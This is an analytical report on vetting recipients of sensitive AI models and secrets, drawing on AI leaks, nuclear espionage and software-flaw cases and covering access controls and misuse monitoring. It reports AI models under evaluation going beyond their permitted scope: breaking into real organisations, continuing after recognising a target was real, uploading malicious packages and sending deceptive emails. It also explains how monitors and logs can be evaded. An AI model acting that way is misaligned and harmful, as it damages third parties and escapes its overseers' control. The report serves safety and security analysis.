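*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how outsiders got access to Mythos. The outsiders belonged to a private online chat, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They combined that person's access with information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, and that Bloomberg's source said they could also reach other unreleased models.

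Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web adds that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had spread beyond those systems or affected its own core systems. In these statements, Anthropic didn't identify the users or explain how they got in. But the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it is fairly safe to believe that somebody got in.

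It is less clear who was at fault. Most accounts describe the unauthorized users as members of a chat group that collects information about unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* instead describes a worker who shared the model with colleagues. If the users were colleagues, the contractor may just have been careless about who needed access. If they were strangers from a chat, an insider let them in, which is a more serious breach of trust. Anthropic's statements also don't specify what checks the contractor's staff had passed.

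David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. His argument restates the leak formula in words and is a good one about the long run, but it doesn't explain a leak on the first day. Even if each of 50 partners had a 10 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of a leak on day one would be only about 1.4 per cent. The reported route ran through a supplier that Anthropic already used, not through a partner, so stricter rules for Glasswing applicants would have made no difference.

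Lindner also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have the model if a random chat group did. That is still a sensible assumption for someone defending a network.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the group chose dull tasks to avoid attention. A monitor for hacking requests would not flag a request to build a website. Anthropic would have been more likely to notice the group if it had checked the model's users against a list of approved people, although that check would also fail if the outsiders shared an approved person's account.

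The weakness may also have started several companies away. Tom's Hardware traces the stolen information back to attackers who reached Mercor through a compromised software tool called LiteLLM. The tool's makers had allegedly relied on fake security credentials from another company. Anthropic could have audited its contractor thoroughly without learning about LiteLLM.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by the end of August the company had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The document dates that work to early April and doesn't present it as a response to the Mythos incident, so it is hard to say what the incident changed.

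The most damaging known case of access through a subcontractor involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In 1972 he joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher purity, a bomb. The Dutch authorities cleared Khan for limited access, but within days he was visiting an enrichment plant that his clearance didn't cover.

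In 1974 Khan's employer needed someone to translate German documents about the newest centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Khan knew the languages, so he spent 16 days in one of the plant's most sensitive areas, where he could walk around and take notes. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had since written to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. Like Ding, he seems to have changed after his first check. A new check before the translation job might have revealed his offer, but his managers considered only his language skills.

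Frits Veerman, a technician who shared an office with Khan, noticed secret drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. The firm moved Khan away from centrifuge work in 1975, but he left for Pakistan that December with designs and the names of suppliers. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If so, the authorities had recognised the risk but underestimated the harm of waiting. By the time a Dutch government inquiry examined the lapses at the end of the decade, Khan was building an enrichment plant. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

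In both cases, a subcontractor's employee got around limits set by the organisation that owned the secret. The big difference is that Anthropic could shut off its model, which ran on hosted computers, whereas Urenco couldn't take back what Khan had learned about centrifuges.

### Passing it on

Information can leak quickly even when most recipients behave well, as happened with Meta's LLaMA language models in 2023. Meta offered the models' weights to researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry. Applicants explained who they were, Meta approved them case by case, and the licence limited them to non-commercial research. Meta announced the models on 24 February. On 3 March someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anybody could then download them.

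Meta checked whether applicants were researchers, and most of them probably were. But being a researcher is weak evidence that someone would keep the weights secret, especially since applicants may have thought sharing them was harmless. Many AI researchers believe that models should be open, so genuine academics could even have been more willing to share. Nobody has publicly established whether an approved researcher leaked the weights or someone copied them from a researcher's machine.

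LLaMA had so many recipients that a leak was likely in any case. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for the model. If it had approved only 1,000 people in the first week, and each had at least a 0.07 per cent chance of causing a leak, a leak would have been more likely than not. No application form can reduce the risk per person much below that.

Meta discovered the leak because it was public. It sent takedown notices to websites that hosted copies, but other copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta to criticise its weak safeguards. But in July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

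People misused LLaMA in minor ways after it leaked, such as producing spam and obscene chatbots, but no disaster followed, partly because its abilities were modest. LLaMA is therefore good evidence about the chance of a leak but not about the harm one could do. A developer that gave thousands of people the weights of a model like Mythos should expect the weights to spread about as quickly, with much worse results.

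### When the recipient answers to someone else

Since 2008 Microsoft has run a programme that tells security companies about flaws in its software shortly before it publishes the fixes. Attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it corrects, and the early notice lets the companies block attacks from the first day. To join, a company must sell protective products to enough customers, sign a non-disclosure agreement and not sell attack tools. Those conditions test need and, to some degree, motive, but not whether the company also has duties to a government.

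Microsoft has proved that one of its partners leaked confidential information. In March 2012 it repaired a serious flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and within days code to exploit the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, the Italian researcher who had discovered the flaw, found data from his confidential report in the code, along with an internal Microsoft label, so the leak had to have come from Microsoft or a company it had told. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement. Microsoft didn't publish evidence of who at the company had leaked the material or why, so the case doesn't prove that a government was involved.

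A leak from Microsoft's partner programme may have led to the 2025 attacks on SharePoint, the company's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A researcher demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in mid-May. Dustin Childs, who works for the security company that ran the contest, said Microsoft's partners received details of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft released its fix on 8 July but traced the earliest attempted attacks to 7 July. It blamed three groups based in China for attacks that reached hundreds of organisations, reportedly including the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Childs thought a leak from the programme was the most likely explanation, and Microsoft investigated whether one had occurred.

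The timing is moderate evidence of a leak. There were 53 days between the contest and the repair, and Microsoft's partners had some of the details for the last 14. If the attackers had found the flaws independently and were equally likely to start on any of those 53 days, there was about a one-in-four chance that they would start during the notice period. Attacks starting in that period were therefore roughly four times as likely if there was a leak. Someone who initially put the chance of a leak at one in five should now put it at about even. The attacks began on the exact day of the last notice, but this adds less than it seems to, because people chose to focus on that day after seeing when the attacks began. Attackers might also have learned about the flaws from someone connected with the contest. Microsoft has not publicly shown that any partner leaked them.

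Chinese law adds to the suspicion. The 2021 reporting rule covers flaws in the products a company sells, so it doesn't clearly require a security company to hand over what Microsoft tells it about Microsoft's products. But the rules encourage wider reporting, and several of the programme's Chinese members have also reported flaws to a database run by China's main civilian intelligence agency. A member company may be unable to satisfy both Microsoft and its own government, and its managers might not be free to say so.

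In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it had limited what it gives companies in countries, including China, that require them to report flaws to the government. These companies no longer receive sample attack code, and they get a general description of each flaw when Microsoft releases the repair, rather than before. This seems a reasonable response to a suspected leak, because Microsoft didn't have to prove who was guilty and the companies can still do part of their job. But their customers now get protection later, including hospitals and small businesses that had nothing to do with any leak.

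Microsoft waited too long to act. It had expelled a partner in 2012. In 2021 the Chinese rule took effect, and Microsoft investigated whether a partner had leaked details before mass attacks on its email software. At any time after the rule appeared, Microsoft could have asked what each partner's government might demand.

### Borrowed vetting

Klaus Fuchs got into the American atomic bomb project because the United States accepted Britain's clearance of him. He was a German physicist who had joined the Communist Party before fleeing to Britain in 1933. When Britain recruited him for its own bomb research in 1941, the security service MI5 had a German police report describing him as a communist. MI5 gave it little weight, understandably, because the Nazi government routinely made such accusations against refugees. Britain needed physicists and cleared him, and he contacted Soviet intelligence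 that same year.

In late 1943 Fuchs went to the United States with a group of British scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them all, and his officers didn't investigate Fuchs themselves. Files that MI5 later released show that one of its officers advised against mentioning Fuchs's politics to the Americans. Britain had cleared Fuchs, so its assurance was true, but it left out his politics, which Groves would most have wanted to know about. While working at Los Alamos, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

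Neither British nor American vetting caught Fuchs. American codebreakers working on wartime Soviet telegrams found evidence pointing to him in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Partly under American pressure, Britain then introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life instead of only checking existing records for damaging information.

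If the Americans had repeated the check, they would have depended on the same British files, because they could hardly have interviewed Fuchs's old acquaintances in wartime Germany. Two independent checks that each caught half of all spies would together have caught three-quarters, but rereading the same evidence adds much less. Groves could more usefully have asked what Britain had found and what it had decided to overlook.

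AI companies also rely on vetting done by others. Anthropic accepts a security firm's statement that it runs background checks on its staff, and a developer may trust an evaluator more readily because competing developers already use it. In each case the developer could ask to see what the earlier check covered, because if everyone relied on everyone else, there may have been no check at all.

### A government that lost its own tools

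The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost a collection of its hacking tools despite guarded buildings, cleared staff and laws against leaking. Those protections make governments seem like the safest recipients. The NSA had developed the tools itself, but a developer that gives an intelligence agency a list of unpatched flaws relies on the same kind of protection.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools online. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had reportedly used for more than five years without telling Microsoft. After the theft, the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, and on 12 May other attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files for ransom. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers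 in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and health service trusts in England. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the attack.

Nobody has publicly proved how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home an enormous quantity of secret material over about 20 years, and that Nghia Pho, an NSA employee, had taken home some too. Both had security clearances and both went to prison, but prosecutors charged neither with supplying the Shadow Brokers. Their cases still show that people with clearances could take secrets home for years.

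Some NSA tools may also have leaked without a disloyal insider. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some NSA tools by March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have captured them during an NSA attack on a computer the group was watching. Unlike a defender, who can repair a flaw quietly, an agency that uses one in an attack risks showing the victim how it works.

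In November 2017 the White House published its rules for when agencies should tell a manufacturer about a software flaw and when they may keep it secret for spying. The rules require agencies to weigh the danger to the public but allow secret exceptions. They couldn't help the victims of WannaCry, most of whom could have protected themselves by installing Microsoft's patch in the two months before the attack.

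Before giving flaws to a government, a developer should therefore ask how long it plans to leave them open, as well as how well it guards them. A thief who breaks into a ministry that reports each flaw to the manufacturer within a month finds about a month's worth of usable flaws, but may find 60 times as many at an intelligence service that keeps them for five years.

### Tests that reached the real internet

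In the summer of 2026, AI companies discovered that Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests how well models can hack, had accidentally let their models attack real organisations. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular had raised $80 million the year before and that several leading AI developers used it. Its funding and clients are decent signs of competence, but they don't show whether a particular test computer is connected to the internet.

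Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic gave another company, Irregular, models without the filters that normally block hacking, and told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test computers did have internet access. When a model couldn't reach its fictional target, it sometimes found a real one and treated it as part of the exercise.

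In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public programming library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers, and Mythos used passwords from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In a third test, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

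Other developers had used the same tests.

| Developer | What its model did | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four separate incidents | Three on 30 July, one on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Broke into a website that shared a fictional target's name | 4 August |
| Meta | Exploited a flaw in an outside company's service | 5 August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | 18 September |

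In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular described all four companies' cases as the same issue. She argues that people had mistaken a problem with one supplier for four companies losing control of four models. This is the shared host problem again. The four developers may have been reassured by each other's choice of evaluator, but they were all relying on the same set-up.

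*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) distinguishes Irregular's incidents from two others that summer. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In the other, the UK's AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers. A check for accidental internet connections would not have prevented either incident.

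It would have prevented Irregular's. Anthropic says that nobody had carefully tested every route to the internet before the evaluations began, and that neither company had watched the logs closely enough. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the way the test computers were set up. Its big security effort that spring had almost completely overlooked outside evaluators. It had often checked only a sample of the records after a test, and the six runs behind the first three incidents were among 141,006 runs. A random 1 per cent sample would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six.

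Anthropic reviewed the full set only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It began the review on 23 July, stopped its cyber tests that day and had found all three incidents by 24 July. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, while preparing records for METR to review, in a batch that the search had left out. According to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, so it couldn't finish the task. It tried to quit, then tried seven more times, but a mistake in Anthropic's testing software prevented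 it. It then found a stranger's computer, gained full control of it and read one person's private information. The run ended only when the model had used up its allowance of text. Anthropic afterwards searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

So the recipient was only partly at fault. Anthropic wrote the instructions that told the models they were offline, and in January its own software kept a model running after the model had tried to stop. The models also contributed. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and for being willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion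 and carried on. Because these were a few accidents rather than an experiment, they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

A model under test can cause harm on its own, whereas secrets and weights do nothing until someone uses them. An organisation that receives such a model therefore has to contain it as well as protect it from theft. Many organisations that are good at preventing theft have had little practice at containment.

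Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests after asking evaluators to follow new rules. Evaluators should normally run tests with no internet access, confirm this before each evaluation, and first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They also have to check that the task is possible, since models try other routes when it isn't. They should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because it can still obey the first instruction if the set-up leaves it connected by mistake. A monitor should stop any run that goes beyond its permitted scope.

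Irregular said it was writing a paper on safer testing, but when Martin asked in early August whether other clients had been affected, it declined to go into details. Google's case became public six weeks later, although Irregular says it had told the developers concerned in late July. Evaluators may owe their clients confidentiality, so Irregular's silence doesn't necessarily mean it was hiding anything from them. Still, other companies that used similar tests would have benefited from a prompt public warning. Developers could allow such warnings in their contracts, as long as clients aren't named.

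### Failures nobody has found

These cases are all known because they were exposed in some way. A stranger posted LLaMA on a public message board, and the people using Mythos showed it to a journalist. A foreign intelligence service that had got hold of Mythos would have kept quiet and might still be using it. Fuchs spied for about eight years before codebreakers found evidence of it.

The distortion can be large. Suppose noisy leaks and quiet ones are equally common, but investigators discover 90 per cent of the noisy ones and 10 per cent of the quiet ones. The known cases will then include nine noisy leaks for every quiet one. A developer that planned its defences around that list would spend far too little on guarding against spies. Like Grimes's three cases, the list leaves out secrets that recipients kept, so it can't show how often trust goes wrong.

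Reports of near misses would help fill the gap, because near misses are more common than disasters and often involve the same weaknesses. METR (2026) set a good example by reporting that it had accidentally left a route to internal data exposed, and that attackers had tried the route and failed. Few recipients volunteer such reports, since they can lose access by admitting a weakness.

The table below shows which checks fit which failures, not how common each failure is. It leaves out trusted employees such as Ivins and Ding, and the sham companies that investigators used to buy radioactive material. The last column relies on hindsight. A developer would have had to choose each check from dozens of others, and some of the checks listed might have failed.

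| Kind of failure | Case | How it came to light | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's access reaches outsiders | Mythos, 2026 (reported, partly confirmed) | The users showed it to a journalist | Compare everyone using the model with a list of approved people |
| A contractor's job outgrows his clearance | Khan, 1972–75 | A colleague reported him | Vet again before each more sensitive task, and act on warnings |
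| A recipient passes the material on | LLaMA, 2023 | Someone posted it publicly | Host the model instead of handing over the weights |
| A recipient has duties to someone else | Microsoft's partner, 2012 (proved); SharePoint, 2025 (suspected) | Attack code contained confidential data; attacks began before the repair | Ask what the recipient's government can demand, and share less detail if the answer is worrying |
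| One organisation relies on another's vetting | Fuchs, 1943 | Codebreakers read Soviet telegrams | Ask what the earlier check found and what it overlooked |
| A government loses what it holds | NSA tools, 2016 | The thieves published them | Search for copies leaving the building, and report old flaws to the manufacturer |
| A well-meaning recipient makes a mistake | Irregular's tests, 2026 | Anthropic reviewed its records after another company's incident | Test for an internet connection before every evaluation |

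## Which safeguards reduce the need for trust?

When a sharer can't find out enough about a recipient, it can often limit what the recipient is able to do. Meta could have prevented the LLaMA leak by hosting the models on its own computers, even without learning more about the applicants.

Official statisticians have used safeguards to reduce the need for trust for decades. They hold tax, health and census records that researchers need but that could expose people's private lives. In the early 2000s, Felix Ritchie and colleagues at Britain's Office for National Statistics developed a way to plan access, which became known as the Five Safes. It covers people, projects, settings, data and outputs, and a strong assurance on one can make up for a weak assurance on another.

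A statistical office can let anyone download a file, without checking who they are, if it first removes enough detail that nobody could recognise a person in it. It can also show researchers almost complete records if they have had training, work on locked-down computers and take away only results that staff have checked. A table showing that one person in a village has a rare cancer would fail that check, because neighbours could work out who it was.

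Unlike the four questions about a recipient, the Five Safes allow strength in one area to offset weakness in another, because most of them describe the sharing arrangement, which the sharer controls. For example, a researcher's poorly secured laptop matters much less if the material never reaches it.

Let *q* be the chance that a recipient would leak the material if nothing stopped it, and *c* the share of those leaks that get past the controls. The chance of a leak is then

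*p* = *q* × *c*.

On the figures first given for the pump maker, the developer can accept a leak risk of up to 0.8 per cent. A risk of 2 per cent is too high, but controls that stop three leaks in four would cut it to 0.5 per cent. If those controls also halved the benefit by slowing the work, the limit would fall to 0.4 per cent and the developer should still refuse.

Multiplying the chance that a recipient is dangerous by the chance that controls fail assumes that dangerous recipients are no better than others at getting around controls. A spy who has fooled the vetting probably is better, so controls protect against careless recipients more reliably than against malicious ones.

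### One applicant, five decisions

The lone researcher who wants to search free software for flaws is a good candidate for this approach because the developer knows so little about her.

| Element | What a statistical office considers | What the developer could do for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether the researcher will follow the rules | Check her identity and publications, which leaves her motives uncertain |
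| Projects | Whether this is a proper use of the data | Agree on ten programs whose maintainers want her reports |
| Settings | Whether the place of access prevents misuse | Give her a remote desktop with no internet connection and no way to copy files out |
| Data | How much harm the material itself could do | Provide a version of the model that finds flaws but won't write finished attacks |
| Outputs | Whether the results could expose anyone | Check each report, send it to the maintainer, and give her a copy after the repair |

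The arrangement makes her uncertain motives less dangerous, but they still matter because she can remember a flaw she saw on the screen and may be skilled enough to write the attack herself. The list of ten programs prevents the open-ended search she originally proposed. If she finishes the ten without trouble, the developer will have better evidence about her and can relax some of the other controls.

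Someone also has to check the model's reports. If it produces 60 a week and each takes an hour to review, reviewing them would require more than one full-time employee.

Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and David Watts argued in 2020 that the Five Safes framework gives no reason to prefer strong technical protections to weak ones, and treats disclosure risk as fixed over time. Both complaints apply to AI. A developer could fill in all five rows with promises rather than technical protections, and the smallpox genome became more dangerous after its release though the data hadn't changed. The framework is therefore better as a list of things to decide than as proof that a decision is safe, and the developer should work through it again whenever the model or the threat changes.

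### What each safeguard can and can't stop

Toby Shevlane set out the theory behind hosted access in a 2022 paper on "structured access", meaning controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from escaping those restrictions by altering or copying it. Hosting helps with both because users never receive the model's weights. It works less well against a customer who trains an imitation on thousands of the system's answers.

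| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Copying or altering the weights | Misuse of the answers, including to train an imitation |
| Dividing the material by need to know | One recipient having everything | Recipients who pool their parts |
| Secure room | Removal of files | Memory and hidden cameras |
| Logging and review | Long campaigns of misuse | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
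| Usage limits | Misuse on a large scale | Harm that takes only a few answers |
| Copies marked for each recipient | Anonymous leaks of documents | Leaks in the leaker's own words |
| Expiry dates | Use of forgotten accounts | Anything copied before the date |
| Contractual penalties | Leaks by firms with money to lose | Leaks that nobody can trace |
| Revocation | Further use | Knowledge the recipient already has |

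The size of a secret affects how well several of these safeguards work. A reader can memorise a short list of mutations, but not a terabyte of model weights. The weights' size also makes a limit on outgoing data effective. If the computers that hold a terabyte of weights could send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 100 days to copy them all, which would give the security team time to notice.

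Dividing material among several people protects it best when the parts are useless alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose five people hold parts of the key to encrypted model weights, any three can unlock them, and each person has an independent 2 per cent chance of betraying that trust. The chance that at least three do so is about one in 13,000, compared with one in 50 for a single keyholder. But once the weights are unlocked and running, whoever controls the computer may be able to copy them.

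Marked copies help investigators trace a leak. A sharer can give every reader a slightly different document by changing a comma or rounding a figure. Five such differences, each either present or absent, produce 32 versions, enough for the 20 people who know about the faster training method. The internal Microsoft label in the 2012 attack code accidentally helped investigators in a similar way. But two readers who compare copies can find and remove the differences, and the marks can't help trace a reader who explains the method aloud.

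How well penalties deter leaks also depends on whether leaks can be traced. If a criminal offers a recipient $1 million for the material and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make the sale unprofitable on average. A small firm that doesn't have $10 million can go bankrupt instead of paying in full, so the penalty may not deter it.

### When customers won't let the developer look

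Logging is the main way to detect misuse by an approved user, but many customers have good reasons to refuse it. Banks and law firms hold information that only certain staff may see. A security firm's prompts may contain a client's source code, and the answers may list unfixed flaws. If an AI developer stored such conversations from hundreds of defenders, its logs would be a valuable target for hackers.

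A developer can scan each request as it arrives and then discard it, but some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. If each had a 1 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of 300 attempts would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. A system that discarded every request would have no record of the failed attempts that could expose the attacker. Stolen accounts are hard to detect for the same reason, because each of the thief's requests can look normal on its own.

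Anthropic therefore ended zero data retention by default for its strongest models in June 2026. Business customers who used Mythos 5 or Fable 5 had to let their conversations be stored for 30 days. (Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards against misuse.) By default, no employee could read the conversations, and a small group of reviewers could open them only for particular reasons, such as an automated flag. A log that the reviewers couldn't alter recorded each access.

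Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. Competitors did not adopt it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised in August to preserve zero data retention, and previewed Private Safety Processing, which would look for patterns without letting staff read the content.

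Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule was a problem even for customers who accepted the security argument. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), having another company store their data meant they had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules. The article also says Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a meaningful period but hadn't shown why it should be 30 days.

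### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and it opened a public test version on 23 November. The customer still has to keep its conversations for 30 days, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search them for patterns such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs of a stolen account, or an AI agent doing things its user never intended. Metz describes these searches as occasional 15-minute scans.

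When the software finds something suspicious, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that an alert includes the category of harm and the identification numbers of the relevant transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer's security team investigates and reports back. Anthropic also learns of the alert, but it can't open the conversations behind it.

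This works well when the customer is honest and someone else misuses its access. Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's account and uses it to plan a break-in, spreading the work over a week. Each request might pass the ordinary filters, but EFS could connect them. The bank has good reason to investigate, and it knows better than Anthropic what that employee normally does.

Sending alerts to the customer works much less well when the customer is the impostor, because the alert goes to the person it is meant to catch. Anthropic would know only that somebody had triggered a warning. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is dishonest, and in a given month the software flags 80 per cent of dishonest customers and 1 per cent of honest ones. About one flagged customer in 13 would be dishonest. If Anthropic asked all 13 for an explanation, each could say it was running an authorised test.

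Anthropic can still suspend a suspicious customer, and its real-time filters continue to run. But somebody has to look at the evidence to tell the 12 honest customers from the other one. OpenAI lets customers share relevant content when they appeal a decision. For its most dangerous models, a developer could go further and require customers to show flagged passages to an independent reviewer, accepted by both sides, if they want to keep their access. Until developers do this, EFS seems a good safeguard for customers the developer has already vetted thoroughly, but a poor substitute for vetting.

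The system also assumes that the customer has a security team. Help Net Security notes that the more than 100 customers who helped design it were large buyers who chose to take part, and that each customer now has to find staff to handle its own alerts. A large bank can do that more easily than the two programmers who maintain the image library.

### What can outsiders verify?

A customer can confirm that records arrive in its storage, control the encryption keys and keep its own log of who reads the records. But Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the encrypted records may include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers, in a form the customer's staff can't read directly.

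Other promises are harder to check. Anthropic says it deletes its temporary copies, but an empty folder at the bank doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a zero-retention arrangement. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that its staff can't see content under EFS, unless the exception applies only to the older arrangement. A bank should have its contract state whether the exception also applies under EFS.

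According to the same documentation, EFS doesn't cover several features, including uploaded files and a tool that runs code on Anthropic's computers. Customers can't rely on the system to block all of these features, so an engineer at the bank could send protected data outside the arrangement by mistake.

There is even less public evidence about detection. Anthropic hasn't published how many attacks the software catches, how often it raises false alarms, or what share of customers investigate their alerts. The public test was only days old at the end of November, so usage figures would have shown little anyway. With Anthropic's permission, a bank could stage a harmless attack and see whether an alert arrives. Independent testers could do the same across many customers and publish the results without revealing any conversations.

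*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a conference talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, discusses confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. With a related technique called remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running. A bank, for example, can compare that statement with a version that experts have inspected instead of taking the developer's word. But the statement changes with every software update, so someone has to inspect each new version. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tetali lists updates, appeals and whom people must still trust among the unsolved problems.

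Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while its models process them. This would protect the bank better, but outsiders would have to trust the automated safety checks almost completely, because no employee could review a disputed case.

### Every safeguard brings in somebody else

EFS shows how protection against one party can mean relying on another. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that when customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's deployment, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. Anthropic then depends on Amazon or Google to run the monitoring properly. Other safeguards also rely on people who need vetting, such as the guards of a secure room or the holders of a split key.

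The calculation should include these additions. The controls in the earlier example cut the pump maker's leak risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If they also brought in a monitoring company with a 1 per cent chance of leaking the same material, the total risk would be about 1.5 per cent. That is better than having no controls, but almost double the 0.8 per cent the developer could accept.

Resellers create a different gap, because the developer vets the reseller and may never learn who is using the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some companies with products built on Claude can offer their business customers zero data retention on Fable models until EFS replaces it. Anthropic may withdraw the offer if someone misuses it, but misuse is harder to discover without stored conversations. Anthropic lets companies send it profiles of their end customers that contain no prompts.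 Requiring these profiles would at least let it compare names with earlier rejected applications, although a dishonest reseller could invent them.

### If the recipient is a state

The foreign ministry is the hardest applicant to control. It may be immune from lawsuits, and its government can protect officials who break the agreement. A marked copy might identify the ministry as the source of a leak. That would embarrass an ally that wants more help, but it would have little effect on a hostile government. EFS would alert the government that may have ordered the misuse.

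Only safeguards that don't need the state's cooperation still work. The developer can run the model on computers outside the state's territory, limit the number of requests and close the account. It can search the ministry's network itself and hand over only the results. It can also report each flaw to the ministry and the software's manufacturer at the same time, so that the flaw becomes less useful for espionage as it is repaired, whatever the ministry intends. If an outside developer had found the flaw behind EternalBlue and reported it this way, the NSA could not have kept it secret.

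Governments often want to use AI on secret networks that no outsider can inspect, and a developer that agrees to this gives up most of these protections. Even with hosted access, the developer's own government may be able to order it to keep an account open or hand over the weights. Moving the computers abroad would only put them within another government's reach.

Nuclear inspections are the best precedent for monitoring a state that has agreed to it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings at a site they had been visiting. North Korea expelled its inspectors in December 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The expulsion gave other countries almost four years' warning but no means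 of stopping the test. A developer with a hosted model is in a stronger position because it can cut off a ministry's access on the day the ministry blocks its monitoring. The ministry will still know about any flaws it has already found.

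## Who should decide who is trusted, and may nationality count?

In the examples so far, the developer has decided whom to trust. In 2026 the US government began to share that decision, and in June it introduced nationality as a test by barring foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

### How Washington joined the decision

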